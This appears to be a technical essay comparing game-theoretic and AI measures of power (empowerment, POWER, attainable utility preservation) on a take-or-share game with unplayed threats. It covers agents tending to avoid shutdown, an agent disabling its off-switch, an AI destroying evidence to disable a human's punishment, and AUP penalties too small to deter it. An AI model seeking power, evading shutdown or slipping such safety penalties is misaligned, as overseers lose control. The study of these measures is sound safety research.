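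Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, dropped the EU application and changed the formula. The new measure uses only the player's own payoffs, and five axioms now single it out for any number of players. To calculate it, we need four payoffs, all judged by the player's real preferences:

- *v*, what the player gets in the actual game;
- *v*′, what it would get if it had another player's preferences;
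- *D*, what it would get if everyone had its preferences;
- *D*′, what it would get if everyone had the other player's preferences.

The player's power is (*v* − *v*′)/(*D* − *D*′), averaged over the other players. If a game has several equilibria, the analyst has to decide how likely each one is.

Power can be negative under this formula. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 wants 0, player 2 wants 0.5 and player 3 wants 1. Player 1 makes player 2 an offer. If player 2 refuses, players 2 and 3 will bargain and meet halfway at 0.75. Player 2 likes 0.25 just as much as 0.75, so player 1 offers 0.25 and player 2 accepts. If player 3 were known to be willing to settle for 0.5, player 2 would hold out for 0.5. Player 3 is worse off because its off-path response is to bargain hard in a negotiation that never takes place, so its power is −0.25.

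### Two tests on the take-or-share game

We can apply the removal test and the preference-sensitivity test to the three versions in which B can punish. In the removal test, deleting B's option to punish lowers B's payoff by 2 in the credible version. It doesn't change B's payoff in the empty and redundant versions, where A makes the same move with or without the option.

The preference-sensitivity test gives the same results as before for the credible and redundant versions, but not for the empty one. In the empty version, A would share if B's payoff from punishing rose from −1 to 1.

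| Measure of B's power | Credible | Empty | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B's choice is decisive if A tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Does changing B's plan alter the result if A's move is fixed? | no | yes | no |
| Removal test: B's loss | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference-sensitivity test: does the outcome change? | yes | yes | no |
| Görlach and Motz, 2024 formula | 1 | 0 | undefined |

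The two tests disagree about the empty version because they vary different things. The removal test closes the courts but keeps B's preferences the same, and a B who would never sue loses nothing. The preference-sensitivity test considers a B who would enjoy suing, and that B would get half the harvest. B's position in the empty version would therefore give power to someone with different preferences, but it gives none to B. The removal test has the better answer for an unplayed threat, since the threat in the empty version affects no one.

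The 2024 formula is based on changes in preferences, but it also gives B no power in the empty version, because B can borrow preferences only from A. With A's preferences, B would want A to take everything and would accept, as it already does. In the credible version, B would punish with its own preferences but accept with A's, so the swap lowers B's payoff from 2 to 0. The result of a preference test can therefore depend on which other preferences we consider. The redundant version has no score because A and B both like sharing best, which makes *D* equal to *D*′ and the formula's denominator zero.

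The removal test also requires us to choose which response to delete. If we delete B's option to accept in the empty version, B has to punish, so A shares and B's payoff rises from 0 to 2. This is why B might use a bet to commit itself to punishing.

### Can an ability depend on what someone wants?

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, distinguish being unwilling to do something from being unable to do it, and on that basis they reject every measure of power that refers to the player's preferences. They conclude that studying an equilibrium cannot tell us how much power anyone has. On this view, B should get the same score in all three versions, as it does in the first row of the table.

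Napel and Widgrén reply that saying someone has an ability is different from measuring it. A form of xenon used in hospital lung scans can cause cancer, and so can plutonium, but the risks are very different. To measure someone's power, we have to give more weight to situations that are likely to arise, and in a strategic game, which situations are likely depends on what the players want. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg ask why we should care what a player can do if doing it would never be rational.

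This last point seems right for predicting what A will do, since A takes in the empty version whether or not B is able to punish. But someone writing the rules may not know who will be in B's position. Suppose B's payoff from punishing is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and A will find out which before moving. With the other payoffs as in the credible version, the option to punish is worth 2 to B half the time, so it is worth 1 on average. This average values the rules themselves while still taking preferences into account, but it depends on the probabilities. If only one B in ten would want to punish, the option is worth 0.2. Görlach and Motz show that averaging their 2024 measure in this way can reproduce the Penrose-Banzhaf index for ordinary votes.

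### Nine-tenths of a cake and no power

In another example from Görlach and Motz, two players each want as much of a cake as they can get. With probability 0.9, player 1 receives the whole cake and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 proposes a division, and if player 1 refuses, neither gets anything. Player 2 proposes to keep it all, and player 1, who gains nothing by refusing, accepts. Player 1 gets 0.9 of the cake on average but has a power of zero.

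Player 1 is powerless even though it usually gets the whole cake, because its preferences don't affect the outcome. If it wanted player 2 to have the cake, it would still receive the whole cake nine times out of ten. Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, distinguishes power as influence over the outcome from power as an expected share of the winnings. Player 1 has a large share but no influence. Görlach and Motz accept that there are arguments for measuring either, and they show that the two agree in many games where players divide something without waste.

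The example does reveal a limit of their measure. Player 2 has a power of 1, although it controls the cake only one time in ten. The score is a player's share of the players' combined control, which may itself be small. A reader who wants to know how much is at stake also needs the payoffs.

### Two threats where one would be enough

The Council and the Commission each look weak because either could block Parliament without the other. The removal test has the same problem. Suppose a third player, C, would also sue if A took the harvest, and either lawsuit would leave A with nothing. If we delete only one lawsuit, A still shares because of the other, so each threat seems to be worth nothing. But if we delete both, A takes the harvest and B loses 2.

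One solution is to test groups of players as well as individuals, as Görlach and Motz did with the two EU institutions. Testing groups also distinguishes a duplicate threat from a redundant one, since in the redundant version A would share even if nobody could sue. But it doesn't show how to divide the credit between the lawsuits. To do that, we can delete them one at a time in every possible order and average the loss from deleting each one. Whichever lawsuit is deleted second accounts for the whole loss of 2, so each is worth 1 on average. The Shapley-Shubik index, an alternative to the Penrose-Banzhaf index, averages over orders of voters in the same way.

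The coin tosses in the Penrose-Banzhaf index have a similar effect. If C's lawsuit is available only half the time, B's lawsuit makes a difference in the other half, and its average value is again 1. An index that ignores strategy can therefore detect a duplicate threat that testing one player at a time would miss.

Sometimes every player scores zero. Suppose three players want policies of 0, 0.5 and 1, the existing policy is 0.5, and each player has a veto. No single player can move the policy by changing its mind. Even if the middle player does so, the other two still block each other. In 2023 Görlach and Motz suggested rescaling the scores to add up to 1 when comparing players. The axioms of their 2024 measure rule out a fixed total, which they see as an advantage because the total shows how much the players are blocking one another.

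## Does empowerment register an unplayed threat?

Most of the measures above require an analyst to know what the players want and then solve the game. AI researchers often can't do either, so they have looked for measures of power that depend only on what an agent is able to do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person in much the same way, by giving each more options. Empowerment measures this as the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to what the agent later perceives.

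### Control measured in bits

Suppose you toss a coin to decide whether to press a light switch, and a friend in another room can see only the lamp. Before looking, your friend faces two equally likely possibilities, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the switch works, your friend can tell from the lamp whether you pressed it, so the lamp carries 1 bit of information about what you did. If the bulb is dead, the lamp carries 0 bits.

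Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action *A* and a later perception *S*,

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about *S* beforehand and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once *A* is known. The uncertainty of a set of outcomes with probabilities *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

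The result depends on how often you press the switch. If you always pressed it, your friend would know what you had done without looking, and the lamp would carry no information. Empowerment therefore uses whichever action probabilities would carry the most information, a maximum that engineers call the capacity of a channel. For a sequence of *n* actions starting at time *t*, it is

ℰ = max *I*(*Aₜ*, …, *Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁*; *Sₜ₊ₙ*),

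with the maximum taken over all probabilities for the sequences. The agent doesn't have to behave in this way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, stress that the measure concerns how an agent could affect the world, whether or not it does.

If each action has only one possible result from where the agent is, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Salge and colleagues use a maze in which an agent can move one square in four directions or stay put. On open floor it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can reach only two, which gives 1 bit. In two steps on open floor, it has 25 possible sequences of moves but can reach only 13 squares, so its empowerment is about 3.7 bits.

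In the original formula the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a closed-loop form, in which each action can depend on what has happened so far:

ℰ(*s*) = max Σₜ *I*(*A*₁, …, *Aₜ*; *Sₜ* | *S*₀, …, *Sₜ₋₁*).

Each term is the information that the agent's actions give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already give. The maximum is over every rule the agent could follow for choosing actions, starting from state *s*. The rule that reaches this maximum need not resemble how the agent would act, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it "a device for scoring the state".

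### Other players as part of the environment

The original model consists of the agent's actions, its sensor and "the rest of the system", which includes any other agents. Suppose the lamp has a second switch in another room, and pressing either one changes whether the lamp is lit. If the person in that room never presses theirs, you have 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If you can't see them and they press it with probability 0.1, you have about 0.53 bits. If they press it with probability 0.5, you have none. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports the same effect in simulations with several moving agents. Interacting with a hard-to-predict agent lowered empowerment, so agents that maximised empowerment avoided one another.

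Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this step as a formula. Their setting has a human and a robot, but we can put B in the human's place and A in the robot's. If A chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*), the chance that B's action *b* leads to state *s*′ is

*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *b*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*),

where *P* describes the rules of the game. The formula averages over A's behaviour, and the calculation of B's empowerment then proceeds as if A were part of the machinery.

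Empowerment is a fixed-policy measure, but A can still react to B's actions under a fixed policy. If the person at the second switch watches the lamp and always undoes what you did, their policy is fixed but they still react, and your empowerment over the lamp's final state is 0. A cannot react to B's plan in this calculation, so A's policy is the same whether B would punish or accept. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes the definition in similar terms, with the link from actions to observations held fixed while only the agent's own choice of actions varies.

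### B's empowerment in the take-or-share game

We can now calculate B's empowerment at the start of the game, assuming both players can see how it ends. In the credible version, A's equilibrium policy is to share. The game ends with sharing whether B plans to accept or to punish, so B's empowerment is 0 bits. The redundant version gives the same result. In the no-punishment version, A takes and B can only accept, so B's empowerment is again 0 bits. In the empty version, A takes and B can then accept or punish. These lead to different endings, so B's empowerment is 1 bit.

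Empowerment ranks a threat that fails above one that works. B has 1 bit of empowerment and a payoff of 0 when the threat is empty, but no empowerment and a payoff of 2 when it is credible.

A more general formula shows why. Suppose A takes with probability *t*. If A shares, the ending reveals nothing about B's plan, and if A takes, it reveals the plan completely. The ending therefore carries *t* times the uncertainty about B's plan, which is at most 1 bit, so

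B's empowerment = *t* bits.

B's empowerment is the probability that A takes. The better B's threat works, the lower it gets.

If we don't know A's policy, we might assume that A tosses a coin. B's empowerment is then 0.5 bits in every version with a punishment and 0 in the version without one. The Penrose-Banzhaf calculation gave the same numbers, because both measures depend on how often B's choice makes a difference. Assuming a coin toss removes the upside-down ranking, but it also gives a credible threat the same score as an empty or redundant one.

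| Version | A follows its equilibrium policy | A tosses a coin | A has already taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Empty | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| No-punishment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment counts the options an agent has, whether or not it uses them, so the result isn't explained by B's punishment going unused. Salge and colleagues begin their introduction with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. But you can use a corkscrew whenever there is a bottle to hand, whereas B can punish only if A takes, which a successful threat prevents.

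The gap can grow without limit when the game repeats. If the empty version is repeated for ten years, B's empowerment is 0 bits in the equilibrium where A always shares. In the equilibrium where A always takes, B could accept or punish each year, so there are 2¹⁰ possible histories and B's empowerment is 10 bits. The game's rules and payoffs are the same in both cases, but B's empowerment is highest in the equilibrium where it gets nothing.

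Suppose B can also sue A after A shares, although an unprovoked lawsuit would only cost B money. B's empowerment in the credible version then rises to 1 bit, but all of it comes from B's ability to sue someone who has done nothing wrong. If the courts stopped hearing unprovoked lawsuits, B's empowerment would go back to 0 and A would still share.

### Scoring the position after taking

A defender of empowerment can say that this is too much to expect of it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism". Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, say that it concerns an agent's potential influence and not the course of events that follows. On this view, empowerment scores an agent's situation at a given moment. B can't change anything by acting at the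 start of the credible version, but it can after A has taken. B's empowerment at that point is 1 bit if it can punish and 0 if it can't, as the last column of the table shows.

This is a fair account of what the number means. Calculating B's empowerment at every position, including those that nobody reaches, would reveal B's option to punish. It wouldn't show whether B would use that option, since the score after taking is 1 bit in all three versions: credible, empty and redundant. The versions differ only in their payoffs, which aren't used to calculate empowerment.

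The problem also returns when empowerment is averaged across positions, which is the usual way of combining them. Salge and colleagues define average empowerment by weighting each state by its probability. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* uses such an average for a grid of sites that each point up or down. A site has 1 bit of empowerment when its neighbours lean one way and 0 bits when they are evenly split, so the average depends on how often each happens. In the take-or-share game, the position after taking has a probability of 0 when B's threat is credible and 1 when it is empty. B's punishment therefore adds nothing to the average when it deters A.

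The choice of measure matters in practice if someone builds an AI system to maximise B's empowerment. If the system could foresee A's reaction, it would have a reason to make lawsuits more painful for B and to let A know. A would then take, raising B's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit and reducing B's payoff from 2 to 0.

### The empowerment of the player under threat

B's threat doesn't reduce A's empowerment in the basic game. A's empowerment is a more promising place to look for the threat, because calculating it holds B's whole strategy fixed, including what B would do if A took. But punishment only replaces the ending in which A keeps the harvest with one in which A loses it. A can still bring about two endings, so A's empowerment is 1 bit in every version.

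Now suppose that A can do one of four things with any grain it has left at the end. If B would accept A's taking, A can either share or take and then choose among the four uses, which gives eight endings, or 3 bits of empowerment. If B would punish it, taking leaves A with no grain and adds only one ending to the four from sharing, for a total of five, or about 2.3 bits. B's readiness to punish lowers A's empowerment even though A never takes and B never punishes.

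A's empowerment is lower in the credible version than in the empty one, as it should be, but it is just as low in the redundant version, where A would share anyway. It also depends on how many outcomes the punishment leaves open to A. If B's punishment were exile and A could choose among eight places to go, A would have twelve possible endings and about 3.6 bits of empowerment, more than with no threat. A reduction in A's empowerment can therefore reveal an unplayed threat only when the threatened response would narrow A's options, and it doesn't show whether the threat affected what A did.

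### Transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment extends empowerment to influence between agents. It is the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's later perceptions. In the take-or-share game, A and B see the same ending, so B's transfer empowerment over A equals B's ordinary empowerment, and the failed threat again scores highest.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure called transfer empowerment, which is the influence of one agent's action on another agent's next action. AI agents that learn together may come to expect particular behaviour from their partners instead of reacting to what the partners do. To counter this, the researchers added transfer empowerment to the agents' reward, so that an agent gained from being responsive. In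 a task where one agent had to send messages to another, agents with this extra reward earned more during training.

Van der Heiden and colleagues contrast their measure, transfer empowerment, with an earlier one by Natasha Jaques and others, which counts only the information between actions that agents actually take. The earlier measure is low whenever behaviour is predictable. Transfer empowerment can be high even if the sender always does the same thing, as long as the receiver would react to a change. This is close to what we need to register an unplayed threat, since A's taking is also a change that never happens.

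It still gives B no influence over A, because A's only move comes before B's. Herbert Simon's warning about inferring influence from the order of events applies here too. In the repeated game, B's action can affect what A does the following year. After A has taken, A shares the next year if B punishes and takes again if B accepts, so B's transfer empowerment is 1 bit. But again, play never reaches this position if the threat works.

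The calculation is more informative in the other direction, from A's action to B's. Suppose B can also move after A shares, as in the unprovoked lawsuit example. In the credible version, B sues if A takes and leaves A alone if A shares. A's action therefore determines B's, and A's transfer empowerment over B is 1 bit. In the empty version, B does nothing in either case, so A's transfer empowerment is 0. The measure thus separates a threat that B would carry out from one it wouldn't. However, the 1 bit is assigned to A as influence over B, even though the same responsiveness gives B power over A. The redundant version also gets 1 bit.

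In all these calculations, the receiver follows a given policy. Van der Heiden and colleagues change that policy during training, but they don't ask how the receiver would behave if the sender adopted a different plan.

### Coupled empowerment

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) uses several kinds of empowerment to control an enemy in a video game. The enemy chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and its transfer empowerment over the player. In the basic set-up the weights are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, so the enemy tries to keep its own options open, limit the player's and stay near enough to affect what the player perceives. With a positive weight on the player's empowerment, the same method produces a helpful companion.

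The enemy predicts the player's next move by assuming that every action is equally likely. This is convenient for a game designer, who can't know how people will play. But nobody can deter a player who moves at random. An enemy that reasons this way could block a door, but it could not predict that the player would avoid the door for fear of what would happen there.

### Agents that adjust to one another

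Some recent work does let other agents respond. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as interference. In the simplest case, an agent whose signal has power *P* and whose sensor has noise *N* has an empowerment of

½ log₂(1 + *P*/*N*).

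With *P* = 3 and *N* = 1, this is 1 bit. If another agent's actions add 2 to the noise, it falls to 0.5 bits.

Each agent has a limited amount of power to spread over its possible actions. Shah and colleagues let each agent choose the spread that maximises its own empowerment given the others' choices, and repeat this until no agent can gain by changing. This gives a Nash equilibrium, so the measure does not simply treat the others' policies as fixed. But the agents choose only how to spread random actions, so none can adopt a plan such as "punish if A takes", and none has any goal besides its own empowerment. When an agent then picks its actual move, it assumes that the others do nothing.

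In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums controlled by different agents. When one agent was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the other back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together. The stronger agent dominates the weaker one here by actually pulling on it, so this is not a case of an unplayed threat.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an AI assistant that helps a user while a bystander shares the same space. Both people move around a small grid towards their own goals, and the assistant can move boxes that block their way. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at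 random.

Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the actions available to them. For assistants that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%, with the highest figure coming from assistants that could also freeze the bystander for three steps. When Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where it had previously fallen, but the user reached fewer goals.

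The user and the bystander follow fixed policies throughout, and Yang and colleagues say their study is "not an equilibrium analysis". They also use a variant called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agents' actual policies, without taking the maximum. Effective empowerment would be 0 for both players in all four versions of the take-or-share game, because each player's equilibrium behaviour is completely predictable.

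The assistants that froze the bystander did so each time it tried to move near the user. A real person would probably learn to keep away, and the freezing would stop. Ordinary empowerment could still reveal the threat, because its calculation would include routes past the user, which would end in a freeze. Effective empowerment might not, because a person who has learned to keep away no longer tries those routes. Yang and colleagues suggest that future work study bystanders who adapt in this way.

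## Do attainable-utility measures register it?

Empowerment depends on how many endings an agent can bring about, not how good they are. Attainable utility depends on a goal, which AI researchers usually express as a reward function that gives a number to each situation an agent might be in. An agent's attainable utility is the best expected reward it could get from its current situation. In the credible version of the take-or-share game, A's attainable utility for its own payoffs is 2, because taking would leave it with 0. In the no-punishment version, its attainable utility is 3.

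### Averaging over possible goals

An outsider may not know an agent's goal, and a powerful agent could do well at many. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, therefore average attainable utility over many reward functions. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which one agent moves between states and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the best expected total reward from state *s* under reward function *R*, where a reward *t* steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its value and γ is between 0 and 1. Then

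POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't change. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With *n* such states to choose from, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

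Turner and colleagues asked whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. Suppose an agent can end up in one state by going left, or in either of two by going right. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the left state's reward with that of one of the states on the right produces a reward function that favours going right. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as left. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one state, so by similar reasoning most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, at least for agents that care enough about the distant future.

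In this model, any other agents are part of the environment. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player's reward function varies, but the ghosts, which kill the player on contact, follow the same rules throughout. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER tends to disempower others.

### POWER with several players

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the definition to games. Each player has a type, which determines its reward function, and a strategy that can depend on its own type. If σ is a list of everyone's strategies, player *i*'s power is

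POWER(*i*, σ) = E[maxₐ *f*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *a*, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here *t*ᵢ is the player's type, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and *f*ᵢ is the player's expected reward from action *a*. The player may choose a different action for each of its possible reward functions, but σ₋ᵢ stays fixed.

Stavrianos and Turner proved that in games where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' powers add up to at least that total, and their sum equals it exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, the total is always 0. When both players always play rock, each could win by switching to paper while the other stayed with rock, so each has a power of 1, although they can't both win. When both choose at random, neither can gain by switching, so each has a power of 0.

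Turner explained in the comments that he had first thought of power as the ability to get your way against everyone else's best efforts. The published definition instead assumes everyone else follows the given strategies. It leaves out the power a player can gain by binding itself in advance, for example by tearing off the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Turner called this "an intriguing problem, but out of scope".

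A related measure, from *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (Stavrianos, 2021), has the same limitation. It compares the expected outcome before and after a player's actual move, again holding the strategies fixed, so a move that was certain in advance has no impact. Since A and B both play predictably in the take-or-share game, neither has any impact in any of the four versions.

Treating the other players' strategies as fixed is legitimate if they are fixed. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that a player whose opponents have fixed strategies faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but that this no longer holds when the opponents are also learning. Multi-player POWER holds the other players' policies fixed, so it is poorly suited to finding unplayed threats.

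### B's average in the take-or-share game

To calculate B's average attainable utility, we replace B's payoffs with random rewards and keep A's payoffs the same. Let *x* be B's reward if A shares, *y* its reward if A takes and B accepts, and *z* its reward if A takes and B punishes. Each is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. We count only the reward for the final outcome. The resulting average is what POWER approaches as γ approaches 1 if the players stay in that outcome once they reach it.

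Suppose first that A follows its equilibrium policy from each version, whatever B's rewards are.

- In the credible and redundant versions, A shares and B gets *x*, which is 1/2 on average.
- In the no-punishment version, A takes and B has to accept. B gets *y*, which is also 1/2 on average.
- In the empty version, A takes and B chooses between accepting and punishing. B gets the larger of *y* and *z*, which is 2/3 on average.

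Now suppose that A knows B's rewards and that we solve the game again for each set of them. In the credible and empty versions, B would punish if *z* is larger than *y*, which happens half the time. A then shares, and B gets *x*, or 1/2 on average. The other half of the time, B would accept, so A takes. B then gets *y*, which is the larger of *y* and *z* in these cases and so is 2/3 on average. B's overall average is

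½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔ = 7/12.

In the redundant version A shares regardless, and in the no-punishment version A takes regardless, so B's average is 1/2 in both.

| Version | B's average, A's policy fixed | B's average, equilibrium solved again | B's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 1/2 | 7/12 | 2 |
| Empty | 2/3 | 7/12 | 0 |
| Redundant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| No-punishment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With A's policy fixed, B scores highest when its threat fails, as it did with empowerment. Turner writes in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that his formal measure of power seems better than empowerment, but the two measures rank the four versions of this game in the same order.

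The recomputed-equilibrium average registers the threat. It is 1/12 higher in the credible version than in the no-punishment version, and the whole difference comes from punishments that B never carries out. Being able to punish makes no difference when B would accept. When B would punish, A shares, so B gets *x* instead of *y*. In these cases *y* is the smaller of two random numbers and averages 1/3, while *x* averages 1/2. B therefore gains 1/6 on average in half the cases, or 1/12 overall.

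The threat helps B in two of the six equally likely orderings of the three rewards, those where B would punish and prefers sharing to accepting. In one ordering, B would punish but likes sharing least, so the threat leaves it worse off. An example is someone who would sue over a stolen harvest but dislikes getting half of one. In the other three orderings, B would accept, so there is no threat.

B could also score 7/12 without a threat. If A chose by tossing a coin, B would get *x* half the time and the larger of *y* and *z* the other half, which averages 7/12. But B would then gain by actually punishing, and B would get the same score in the redundant version. We therefore have to look at what the players do to find out where the extra 1/12 comes from.

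The result also depends on A knowing what B wants. In Stavrianos and Turner's games, a player's strategy can depend on its own type but not on anyone else's. If A knows only that B's rewards are random, A expects B to punish half the time. Taking is then worth 1.5 to A on average and sharing is worth 2, so A always shares. B's average falls back to 1/2 in the credible and empty versions, the same as with no punishment. To register the threat, the calculation must therefore let A's move vary with B's preferences as well as solve for an equilibrium.

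### When only one player adapts

A 2022 version of POWER models a human and an AI that learns much faster, and lets only the AI respond to the other player. The human first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. The human's policies are then frozen while the AI learns its best response to them. The human's POWER is how well the frozen policies do once the AI has adapted, and the AI's POWER is how well the AI does against them. This avoids having to choose between equilibria when a game has several.

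In experiments with this measure, the two players were on a grid of nine squares, and neither could block the other. When the AI was in the central square, which offers the most moves, the human had more POWER if their rewards were identical and less if their rewards were unrelated. With unrelated rewards, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all positions was about −0.5. It rose to zero only when the players' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

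Whether this measure registers an unplayed threat depends on who holds the threat. Suppose the human is B and the AI is A, and A's payoffs are those from the credible version. While A moves at random, B learns to punish A for taking whenever B prefers punishing to accepting. A then learns to share with a B who would punish and take from one who wouldn't. B's average is 7/12, the same as when we solve for the equilibrium each time.

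If the human is A and the AI is B, the human learns to share, because taking is worth only 1.5 against a B that punishes at random. The human's policy is then fixed, so the human keeps sharing regardless of what the AI wants or plans. The AI's average is 1/2, as it would be if it couldn't punish. The AI's threat therefore adds nothing to its POWER, because the human in the model doesn't consider what the AI would do.

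### The same threat from A's side

Suppose A is an AI that can disable B's punishment before the game starts, for example by destroying the evidence B would need in court. Let *x*, *y* and *z* now be random rewards for A, for the same three outcomes as before. In the credible version, A can share or it can take and be punished, so its attainable utility is the larger of *x* and *z*. If it disables the punishment, its attainable utility is the larger of *x* and *y*. Both are 2/3 on average, so A's POWER doesn't change.

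Attainable utility preservation is a method for stopping AI agents from causing damage that their designers forgot to forbid, and it gives a different result. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function doesn't mention the equipment. Their method gives the agent some extra reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could do at them. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the agent's attainable utility for the extra reward function *Rᵢ* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

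PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent maximises its ordinary reward *R* minus a scaled version of the penalty:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*)/SCALE(*s*).

SCALE is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), and the designer chooses λ to set how cautious the agent is. The hope is that if an agent stays able to pursue random goals, it will also stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

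For a random reward function, the penalty for disabling B's punishment is the gap between the larger of *x* and *y* and the larger of *x* and *z*. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum. Here the larger one is the largest of *x*, *y* and *z*, which averages 3/4, and the two numbers average 2/3 each. The average penalty is therefore

2 × ¾ − (⅔ + ⅔) = 1/6.

Disabling the punishment is good for an A that wants to keep what it takes and bad for an A that wants to be punished. POWER averages over these goals before comparing, so the gains and losses cancel. The preservation penalty compares attainable utilities for each goal separately and then adds up the differences.

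| Version | A's average before and after disabling | Average penalty | A's best actual payoff before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/6 | 2, 3 |
| Empty | 2/3, 2/3 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Redundant | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/6 | 2, 2 |

As with A's empowerment, these calculations hold B's whole plan fixed, including the punishment. For B's numbers, we hold A's policy fixed at "share", which doesn't include A's reason for sharing. An unplayed threat can therefore affect the measured options of the player it constrains without affecting those of the player who holds it. Solving the game again for each of A's reward functions wouldn't change A's numbers, because B moves last and its best response to taking depends only on its own payoffs.

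A's POWER can also register the threat if the punishment leaves A with fewer outcomes to choose from. When A could put its grain to four uses, there were eight possible outcomes if B would accept and five if B would punish. A's POWER would be 8/9 in the first case and 5/6 in the second.

### How much the preservation penalty can detect

The penalty is the same in the redundant version as in the credible one, even though B loses nothing in the redundant version when the punishment is disabled. This is because the penalty measures a change in what A can do and doesn't depend on how much B loses. *Be Considerate* (2021) contrasts this focus on the agent's own abilities with an approach that considers how the agent's actions affect others. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said the penalty uses the agent's abilities largely because a human's possible actions are hard to specify.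 He also said the method doesn't distinguish between a person reacting to the agent and a mechanical effect such as wind blowing through an open door.

A penalty may also be too small to change what the AI does. With many random reward functions, SCALE averages 2/3 per function, so the AI loses about λ/4 for disabling the punishment. If we rescale A's payoffs so that the best outcome is worth 1, disabling the punishment gains A 1/3, so this penalty alone would deter the AI only if λ were above 4/3. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 as their default, and found that agents with λ above 1 never finished a task by reaching the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the lack of a principled way to choose λ among the method's main limitations.

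The number of extra reward functions matters too. If sharing has the highest of the three rewards, disabling the punishment doesn't change A's attainable utility. An AI with only one random reward function would therefore have a one-in-three chance of facing no penalty. With five, which was enough in one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the chance is 1 in 243. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random reward function worked well in larger simulated worlds, but in an environment with only three outcomes, a single function has far fewer chances to register a change.

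Turner and colleagues also tested the penalty on an agent that would be shut down within two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. The full method, which looked several steps ahead, did not disable the switch. A version that penalised only decreases in ability did disable it, because staying on increased what the agent could do. The shutdown was going to happen whatever else the agent did, so it was not an unplayed threat. In the take-or-share game, the decrease-only version would halve the average penalty to 1/12.

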